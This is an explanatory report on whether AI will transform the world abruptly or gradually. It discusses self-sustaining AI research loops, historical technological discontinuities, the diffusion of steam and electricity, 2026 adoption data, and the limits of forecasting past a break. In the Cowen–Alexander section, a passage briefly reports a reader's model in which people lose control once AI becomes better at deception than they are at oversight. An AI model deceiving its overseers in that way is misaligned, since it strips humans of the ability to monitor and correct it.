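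Public tests also show rapid improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems given the code and data from published papers could reproduce the results about 20% of the time, and that fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test. However, reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one.

METR tried to measure original contributions by AI models, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% speedup took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy about a further 4%, but the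 models made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such a system to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to climb for the rest. A fast early gain from AI could therefore be a one-off rather than the start of an acceleration. Nobody can tell which it is from the early gain alone, because that depends on whether each new model reaches higher branches than the last.

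### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to sustain itself. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Suppose a one-point gain makes AI research 15% more productive. On their estimates, the extra research eventually makes AI software about 15% more efficient, which raises the score of later models by about one more point (0.15 × 6.5). Each point then leads to another, so progress can continue without more people or computing power. If each point raises research productivity by less than 15%, the gains shrink with each round.

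Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from using AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so each point would produce only about 0.6 of another. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Using METR's survey figures of 1.4 to 2 times instead gives 2% to 4% a point.

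This is the most careful public estimate, and it suggests the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, but the conclusion is sensitive to uncertain assumptions. The 15% threshold assumes that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold each year. If that is right and the other assumptions hold, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold a year since AI coders came into wide use, which would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note.

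The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year in which AI became far more useful to researchers, so the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their September 2026 paper, they also say that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It is still informative that leading researchers at rival companies and universities take the possibility seriously, although some of them work for firms whose value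 depends on rapid progress.

Whether progress would keep accelerating past the threshold depends heavily on computing power, which AI researchers need both to run and to carry out experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can in one version of their model, but not in the version that assumes useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. In that second version, many AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. The data are too limited to settle which version is right, though researchers already learn a lot about large systems from small ones, which somewhat favours the first.

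AI progress is also limited by training time, which can be three months or more for a leading model, however many researchers are available. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that models borrowed from economics make infinite growth at a finite date look easier to reach than it is, and that they leave out the time each round of AI improvement takes. If every generation of AI takes at least three months, only twenty generations fit into five years, so capability can't become infinite in that time. It could still grow faster than exponentially, for example if three successive generations were two, four and eight times as capable as the one before. Even without becoming infinite, such growth would overturn most fifty-year forecasts.

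It is hard to be confident about any of this from outside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of this evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues most wanted to know how much a more capable model adds to research, which a company could estimate by giving different teams different models.

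Even if AI research sped itself up in a runaway loop, economic growth might rise little at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. AI tends to improve fastest at work that a computer can check immediately, such as mathematics or making a program run faster. A system could become superhuman at this work and remain mediocre at running a hospital, where feedback is slow and the data are poor. Narrow progress could also lead to broader abilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to build AI that learns a new job from a few examples. Economists could tell these outcomes apart in growth statistics only after firms had put the new systems to work.

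## Would AI change the world abruptly, or spread as earlier technologies did?

AI could change the world abruptly if its abilities leapt ahead, if firms and governments adopted it very quickly, or both. A few past technologies have leapt centuries ahead of their earlier trends, but economies have taken decades to make full use of even the most important inventions.

### Sudden jumps

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for discontinuities, or sudden jumps in progress. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each trend, they calculated the past rate of progress and how many years early each advance came compared with that rate.

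In one example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention has since raised it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. That gain took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which exceeded a century. Many of these rest on patchy data. Columbus's second voyage, for instance, counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of messages across the Atlantic, but there is barely any record of earlier crossings. They therefore also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for each jump to stand out. Only 14 of the jumps of more than a century passed, and these came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and nuclear weapons in 1945. Grace (2020) counts another five events that caused clear jumps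 of between ten and 100 years.

AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace in one jump, measured by energy released per weight of explosive. Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. Gunpowder, which Chinese alchemists discovered about 1,100 years before Hiroshima, is about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The best chemical explosives of the Second World War were about 1.6 times as powerful as TNT, so explosive power had doubled about once every 650 years. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4.4 tonnes and had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 3,400 times its own weight. Going from 1.6 to 3,400 takes about eleven doublings, which would have taken about 7,200 years at the old pace.

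This calculation assumes that the old trend was exponential. If explosives had instead gained a constant amount of power each year, the jump would be more than three million years. The choice of curve can also make a jump much smaller. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

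Most of the jumps were in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Of the 16 trends in single features, 11 had a jump of more than a century of progress. None of the six trends that more closely measured what people wanted from a product, such as how well a drug treats syphilis, had a jump that large. One likely reason is that a determined builder can set a record in one feature by doing much worse on other features or on price. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper.

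A jump can also be followed by faster progress. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. That was a break in the history of books, but the world economy kept growing slowly for centuries.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, it offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. It found at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress in 32% of its trends, a share that is therefore probably too high for technology in general. The trends averaged about one such jump per thousand years each, which would give a typical measure at most a 5% chance of one in the next fifty years. But AI researchers follow hundreds of measures, so a large jump in one of them would not be very surprising. A jump in the cost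 of doing most jobs would matter far more.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, image recognition and computer chess, jumped ahead by even ten years of progress at its earlier rate. This is weaker evidence of gradual change than it seems, because a jump measured this way is harder to achieve in a field that already moves fast. A technology that doubles in performance every year would have to improve a thousandfold at once to jump ten years ahead.

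### Why steam and electricity took decades

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from invention to general use. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but for decades steam added almost nothing to Britain's growth. Crafts estimated steam's contribution in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), counting railways and steamships as well as engines in mines and factories.

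| Period | What steam added to the yearly growth of British labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam power's economic contribution peaked about a century after Watt's patent. Early engines burned so much coal that water wheels were often cheaper. Steam power spread widely only after engineers learned to build efficient high-pressure engines. Much of the later gain came from railways, which took decades to invent and build.

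Electricity spread faster, but still slowly. The economic historian Paul David traces its adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in New York and London in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1919. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David attributes roughly half of that rise to electrification.

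David attributes the delay to the design of factories. A steam engine drove every machine in the building through shafts and belts, so builders stacked floors close to the engine and put the machines that needed the most power nearest to it. At first, most owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings, and could stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new factories, but owners had little reason to scrap old ones that still made money.

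Computers followed a similar course. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and dates the promised surge in productivity to the late 1990s. A 2025 article in the IMF's magazine nevertheless describes the gains from information technology as unprecedented in speed and size, compared with the early gains from steam, and concludes that society has become better at using new technologies.

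The lag seems to have shrunk from about a century for steam to four decades for electricity, but whether it shrank again for computers depends on the starting date. The lag for computers was 25 years if we count from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but about 45 years, no shorter than for electricity, if we count from the first commercial computers, around 1951.

If AI spreads at the pace electricity did, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 as we would from the opening of Edison's power stations, the large gains would arrive in the 2060s. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that a break will come by 2030, but it gives little reason to expect none by the 2070s.

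### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base a general view of AI on these lags in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so their view allows for very large effects. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that will decide its own future. They expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades, but they offer this as a median outcome and give no probabilities.

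Their main argument is that people confuse three kinds of progress. *Methods* are new techniques, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that make AI more capable. *Applications* are products people can use, such as a code editor with AI built in. *Adoption* happens when people and organisations start to use these products and change how they work. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan further splits adoption into early use by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations and rules.

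Different constraints limit how fast each step can happen. A model can do well in tests but still be too unreliable to sell, and finding its mistakes takes time in real use. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Once a product works, users have to learn what it is good for. Firms may then need to redesign jobs, and governments may need to rewrite laws, which requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks.

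They also argue that AI often speeds up parts of the work that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made those parts efficient. Some gains also cancel out. If AI lets lawyers on both sides of a dispute produce twice as many documents, neither side is better off and the case may take longer.

This account explains why rapid progress in the laboratory can leave daily life almost unchanged, but it is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change what anyone thinks of their view, because it concerns what happens after AI has become capable. They also say the core of their thesis is this chain of causes rather than any specific effect. The timescale is the easiest part to test, because they would be wrong if AI transformed most industries within five years of becoming able to do the work.

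### Why AI might spread faster

Unlike a steam engine, an AI system could do much of the work of its own adoption if it can read a company's manuals, write the software that connects it to existing records and train the staff. A firm might adopt it much as it hires a new employee, without rebuilding anything. This is the most serious challenge to the comparison with electricity, because David attributes the delay to how much people had to redesign and rebuild.

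In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan uses software engineering, where AI has advanced furthest, to defend his expectation that AI will take decades to change the world. He divides the work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for failures. AI now writes most of the code, but people have expanded the other two parts, and by his account the number of software engineers is still growing. His interviewer, the political scientist Yascha Mounk, responded that companies designed around AI from the start might replace more of the human judgement involved.

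Narayanan's example shows that AI can't replace programmers just by writing most of the code, but it leaves open whether people will always have to do the rest of the job. A company might let AI check most of its code once the AI made fewer mistakes than the staff, and insurers could cover losses from any failures. That seems much easier for a new software firm than for a hospital, where the law requires a named professional to be responsible. AI may therefore spread quickly in some industries and take decades in others.

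Software also needs no new factories to reach its users. ChatGPT is often said to have reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that people can have access to a tool without using it well, so deployment is not the same as diffusion. ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has removed one source of delay and probably made diffusion slightly faster.

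In a podcast exchange reproduced in a 2025 post by Wladawsky-Berger, Narayanan went further and said that technology adoption does not seem to be getting faster at all. This is compatible with the IMF article's claim about information technology, because people may take as long as ever to adopt each new tool while each tool adds more to productivity once adopted.

Other critics accept that AI will spread gradually but deny that this makes it normal. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual arrival does not imply continuity with past technologies. Britain's industrial revolution supports this criticism, since it was slow and still changed the course of history. Narayanan himself told Mounk that AI may be a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolutions, which would make it a break by most definitions. He and many of his critics therefore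 disagree largely about how fast the change will come and whether people will stay in control.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. The human research workforce grows by only a few percent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing many times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect total research effort to grow at roughly AI's pace once AI can do research as well as people.

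Falling research productivity makes it harder to fit a century of progress into a decade, but does not rule it out. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so it would halve nearly eight times over a century's progress. Making that progress in a decade would take about ten times the world's present research effort at the start and about 2,000 times at the end. If AI began by matching all human researchers and its effort then grew tenfold a year, it would pass the 2,000-fold level in a little over three years. Slow experiments and scarce equipment could still hold back progress.

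Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about discoveries, people might not feel a century of change in a decade. Penicillin, jet travel and the internet changed lives only after people had built factories, airports and networks. Robots might build such things much faster, but elections, court cases and clinical trials that follow patients for years would be harder to speed up.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. But they acknowledge in a note to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their later work gives them some reason to think such self-improvement is not imminent. According to their list of essays, *At a glance*, they published early evidence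 in August 2026 from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though two cases are too few to show how long that will last.

### What the figures for 2026 show

Several measures of AI's progress and use, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, now allow a first test of this question. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared AI's effect on coding with its effect on finished software, in work MIT Sloan described in September 2026. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries about their companies' use of AI, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*.

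| Measure | Result | If AI spreads like earlier technologies | If change will be abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | About 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before | Any pace is possible | Fast growth, probably speeding up |
| US firms using AI | About 18% in November 2025; 22% in July 2026 | A gradual rise for many years | A gradual rise until AI can do whole jobs, then a steep one |
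| Effect of AI on software work | Coding activity up by as much as 180%; releases up 30% | A lasting gap | A gap that closes as AI takes over the remaining tasks |
| Respondents who report that AI adds to operating profit | 37%, about the same as a year earlier | Slow growth | Slow growth at first, then rapid |

Scores on Epoch's index have risen faster since April 2024, but without a sudden leap. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. At the recent trend of 15 points a year, the expected gain over those 13 months was about 16 points, so Astra reached its score less than a month early. Even at the earlier trend of about eight points a year, it would have been only about a year early. One test Makrehchi proposes is whether simple trends continue to predict AI's performance, and on Epoch's index they have since 2024.

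Test scores may also overstate how useful AI has become. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that the easiest tasks to measure are the least likely to resemble complex professional work. Similarly, AI Impacts found that single features of a product jumped far more often than measures of how well it served its purpose.

The Census figures rose by four percentage points in eight months, or six points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, about eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took nearly four decades after Edison's first power stations to supply half of factory power. But the Census counts even firms that use AI only occasionally, whereas David's figures measure the share of factory power that was electric, so the comparison overstates how much faster AI is spreading. People have taken up AI faster than firms have. Stanford Digital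 Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* estimates that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or in their personal lives in May 2026.

The software figures fit Narayanan's division of the work well. If writing code takes a third of the time needed to release a program, and AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast, as a 180% rise in activity would imply, the whole job takes 2/3 + (1/3)/2.8, or about 79% of the time it took before. Programmers could then release about 27% more. The actual rise was 30%. The close match is partly luck, because his thirds are rough, 180% is the top of a range, and more activity does not always mean faster work. Still, the calculation shows that we should expect a modest rise in releases if AI speeds up only one part of the job.

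Profits are less informative, because a project can pay for itself without noticeably changing the profits of a large company. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* cites a Wharton study in which three-quarters of 801 executives reported positive returns on their AI investments, about twice the share in McKinsey's survey who saw an effect on operating profit. Companies may also pass the gains to customers through lower prices as they compete, in which case AI could make society much richer while profits barely moved. For the economy as a whole, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the evidence as early and mixed, though researchers can measure gains in narrow tasks.

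These figures are evidence against the expectation that AI would transform the economy within a year or two of ChatGPT. They don't help much in deciding between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and MacAskill and Moorhouse's, because both pairs would expect slow effects from AI that can't yet do whole jobs. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is a compounding revolution, but writes that it could take a century and that society resists change more now than it did in earlier revolutions.

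Software releases will be a clearer test over the next few years. If coding is a third of the work and AI speeds up only coding, releases per programmer can rise by at most 50%, even if AI writes code instantly. A lasting rise well above 50%, in both established and new firms, would mean that AI had begun to take over the deciding and checking that Narayanan expects people to keep doing.

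## Why might nobody be able to see past a break?

A lasting jump in software releases would be early evidence of a break, but nobody could use it to predict what the 2070s will be like. Anyone who forecasts across a break has to answer three questions: whether it will come, when, and what the world will be like afterwards. They can be confident about one answer without being confident about the others. Seismologists are sure that California's San Andreas fault will produce another large earthquake and can estimate the damage, but they can't say in which decade. With AI, many people think the aftermath is the hardest part to foresee, for several different reasons.

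### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea, common among Marxists, that history follows laws we can use to predict its course. He argued that new knowledge strongly affects history, and that no scientific method can tell us what that knowledge will be, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". So nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

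Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, later illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will soon invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so invents it. Popper thought the same limit applied to calculating machines, because a machine that could work out today what it will discover next year would already have made the discovery.

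This rules out describing a future discovery in detail, but we can still predict that a discovery will come, or what it will do. Someone can expect chemists to find a better battery, and electric cars to travel further as a result, without knowing what the battery will be made of. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI likewise specifies what the machines can do but not how they work. The date is harder to predict because it depends on how many new ideas the work still needs, and we can't count them before anyone has had them.

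Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg used macrohistory, the study of patterns over very long periods, to make similar predictions. In a 2010 overview of models of the singularity, he found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that growth would probably become extremely fast if people could copy minds as they copy software. Researchers can make such predictions without knowing about particular inventions, but can learn little from them about how anyone would live.

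Popper's argument would also matter more after a break. Suppose a break comes in thirty years and then brings a century of discoveries in each decade, the pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could reach. The next fifty years would bring as much discovery as 230 years at today's pace. Describing the 2070s now would be like describing today's world in the 1790s, when Malthus was writing about the limits of the food supply.

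### Minds greater than ours

Vinge, a science-fiction writer, noticed that authors who extended technology realistically could no longer imagine the result. In a 1983 magazine article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He wrote that an author needed a nuclear war to hold back progress in order to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

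An amateur chess player can't predict a grandmaster's every move, because anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. But the amateur can still predict who will win, because the rules set the same goal for both players. Nobody knows what goals superhuman systems would have, so forecasters have less basis for predictions about them.

Vinge made several predictions in the same essay. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He thought bans would fail because each advance in automation gives such a large commercial or military advantage that someone else would build it. He also described the world afterwards, where minds might copy and merge parts of themselves and humanity might die out. His argument about the limits of prediction therefore concerns the aftermath,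 and he did not treat even that as completely unknowable. *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005) later presented the singularity as one of several scenarios.

How much we can foresee also depends on what kind of mind AI has. Vinge distinguished a humanlike mind that runs much faster from one that is qualitatively better, and doubted that a dog could reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. Economists can begin to model fast humanlike minds as a huge increase in skilled labour, but they have no comparable method for minds that think in ways people can't.

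The black hole metaphor allows for some knowledge. In a passage quoted by the Long Now Foundation, Stephen Hawking wrote that prediction breaks down at the singularity. But astronomers can still measure a black hole's mass from outside and predict how stars will orbit it.

For a world after AI, physical limits and incentives could play a similar role. If nothing travels faster than light, whatever leaves Earth today will be at most fifty light years away in fifty years. Energy is a more useful limit. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as people now use. Energy use would reach that level in about 300 years if it grew by 3% a year, and in about 35 years if it grew by 30%. An economy that grew by 30% a year for fifty years would need to produce much more from each unit of energy or move much of its activity into space, because using so much energy on Earth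 would overheat the planet.

A future civilisation's incentives are less certain. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers it plausible that a civilisation able to settle other stars at high speed and capture most of their energy would do so, because more resources help with almost any goal. An anonymous reviewer thought the probability might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls this overconfident but concedes that such judgements are partly subjective.

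### Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) expects AI to be a transformational advance, the first that most living Americans will have experienced. He argues that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of what they would bring, and that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such technologies. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks people argue themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than how a future society would hold together.

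The classical economists' failure to foresee industrial growth supports Cowen, but he gives examples rather than a count. There are also exceptions. In June 1945, a group of atomic bomb scientists led by James Franck warned the American government that it could not keep its monopoly for long and that using the bomb would start an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Franck's group understood the physics and the incentives of rival governments, which was enough to predict the race but not how the Cold War would end.

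The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), accusing him of moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He argued that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, people would not relax just because nobody could say what it would do.

Alexander considered three ways to defend Cowen:

- **Base rates.** Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. His second count is rough, since a species can evolve into its successor rather than lose to it, but the choice of comparison clearly matters more than the counting.
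- **Many scenarios.** If extinction is one of a hundred possibilities, its chance might seem to be 1%. Anyone could then make the world safer by inventing more scenarios.
- **Burden of proof.** Cowen might say that the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the Covid pandemic who took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason not to worry.

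Alexander's objection to counting scenarios also applies to his rule that a statement we know nothing about should get a probability of 50%. If we divide the possible results of AI into extinction and survival, the rule gives extinction 50%. If we divide them into extinction, a worse life and a better life, treating them equally gives extinction a probability of one third. He says his estimate of 33% comes from a lot of thought, but he doesn't derive it in the essay.

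He is only partly fair to Cowen, who supports AI safety research and has funded some of it. Cowen also has other reasons for going ahead with AI: the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, AI could help with other dangers, and delay might let China take the lead. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* distinguishes people who think the risk is negligible from those who would ignore it even if it weren't. Cowen's essay contains some of both views.

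But Cowen's reasons for going ahead are also forecasts. He expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a claim about effects he says nobody can foresee. If destruction is easier than creation, that is a reason to think it more likely, not just easier to describe. And people can predict some things without being able to predict the long run. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* pointed out that engineers can predict that a reactor design might melt down, whatever nuclear power later does to society.

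Cowen does not seem to have answered Alexander directly. In May 2023 he discussed AI risk on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode summary in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model* quotes his main demand, which he addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI will probably kill everyone. Cowen said that researchers had built models of Covid and climate change and tested them against data, but that twenty years of serious discussion had produced no such model of how AI would end the world. One reader built a simple model in which people lose control once AI becomes better at deception than they are at oversight. By the reader's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

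This is a better position than radical agnosticism, because others could in principle meet the demand. But Cowen has no tested model for his own view that the good will outweigh the bad. He is also willing to discuss what AI might do. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, he signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could bring both great riches and large-scale job losses.

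### Errors that grow

In an earlier version of his paper, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) adds that in some complex systems, a tiny difference at the start becomes a very large one later. If societies work like this, nobody could measure the present precisely enough to foresee the distant future, even without new ideas or greater minds. Suppose an error doubles every five years. Over fifty years it becomes 1,024 times as large, so measuring the present a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about fifty years.

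Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day three months from now, but they can say that July will be warmer than January. The best candidates for similar regularities in history are population and output, which add up the decisions of millions of people. But which company builds the first superhuman system, or who governs the country where it does so, may depend on a few accidents.

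Forecasts of averages go wrong in a different way, because a small error in the growth rate compounds. If a forecaster expects growth of 3% a year and the true rate is 4%, output after fifty years will be 7.1 times its starting level instead of 4.4 times, or about 1.6 times the forecast. Ordinary booms and recessions matter much less because they partly cancel out. If growth varies independently from year to year, typically by about 1.5 percentage points around the right average, the typical error after fifty years is only about 11% (1.5 × √50).

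Even when off by a factor of 1.6, the forecaster would have been right that the world would become several times richer. A break could cause a far larger error, and even a small annual chance of one adds up over fifty years. If that annual chance is *h*, the probability of fifty years without a break is (1 − *h*)⁵⁰.

| Annual chance of a break | No break in 25 years | No break in 50 years | Years until a break is more likely than not |
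|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 693 |
| 0.5% | 88% | 78% | 139 |
| 1% | 78% | 61% | 69 |
| 2% | 60% | 36% | 35 |
| 5% | 28% | 8% | 14 |

Karnofsky's 2021 estimate of about a two-thirds chance by 2100 would correspond to a constant 1.4% a year, which makes fifty years without a break about as likely as not. Counting doublings of world output gave a 24% chance over fifty years, which corresponds to just over 0.5% a year. If the chance is 1% a year, a forecast that depends on there being no break in fifty years deserves at most 61% confidence, however well the forecaster understands present trends.

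### How long do the effects of an action last?

Unforeseen events can also erase the effects of what people do now. Tarsney studies this because it matters for *longtermism*, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. He imagines someone who puts the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in, hoping that the difference will last. The difference ends when a later event leaves the world in the same state whether or not that person had acted.

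In Tarsney's main example, the better state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. If people prevent its extinction, a later catastrophe might still destroy it. If they fail, another civilisation might eventually evolve or arrive from elsewhere. Either event would end the difference between success and failure. Tarsney assumes that, from a thousand years ahead, such events happen at a constant annual rate, *r*. The chance that the difference still exists after another *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and adding this up over all later years gives an expected duration of 1/*r* years.

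Suppose an action raises the chance of survival by *p*, and civilisation produces *v* healthy years of life annually. If people stay on Earth and their numbers stop growing, the expected benefit is

*pv* / *r*

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 healthy years of life, while research to prevent pandemics would slightly reduce the risk of extinction. He sets *p* at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and his result implies a *v* of about 6 billion. The research does more good only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about one in 80 million a year. If people settle other stars, the value of civilisation grows roughly with the cube of time, and *r* only has to be below 0.000135. At that rate, the difference has an even chance of vanishing within about 5,100 years.

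Thornley's *Summary* explains why Tarsney's conclusion is mixed. Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is towards the high end of plausible rates, so longtermism does fairly well if people settle space. But a civilisation confined to Earth probably faces more risk than the lower threshold allows. However, Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, and two of the inputs are ones nobody can measure well. If the same money reduced the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and civilisation were worth a hundred times as much a year, the threshold for life on Earth would rise 500,000-fold, to about 0.006.

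Allowing for uncertainty further strengthens the case for longtermism, but in a way many people distrust. Thornley describes a case where the research comes out over a hundred billion times better than public health because of a scenario with a probability as low as one in a trillion.

The model is much less discouraging over fifty years. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney found, by the astronomer Martin Rees, is a 50% chance that humanity won't survive the century. That implies an *r* of 0.0069, at which a difference would still have a 71% chance of lasting fifty years. But that rate is for something as basic as survival, and a tax law or a school curriculum can lose its effect in many more ways.

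Tarsney also notes that if we don't know the rate of an event, our estimate of it falls the longer we go without one. Suppose 0.1% and 2% a year are equally likely. The chance of an event in the first year is 1.05%. After fifty years without one, the lower rate is 72% likely, so the annual chance falls to about 0.6%. In the same way, a long period of steady growth lowers the estimated chance of a break.

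### Is a break easier to foresee than its aftermath?

Most arguments for unpredictability apply more strongly to what happens after a break than to whether one will come, which is some reason to treat the two questions differently.

| Argument | That a break will come | When it will come | What the world will be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper: we can't know future discoveries | Weak, because we can predict what machines will do without knowing how | Moderate, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing | Strong wherever new knowledge matters |
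| Vinge: we can't model greater minds | None, since he expects them | None, since he gives dates | Strong for plans and inventions, weak for physical limits |
| Cowen: nobody foresees radical technologies | None, since he expects a major change | Weak | Moderate, because he has examples but no count |
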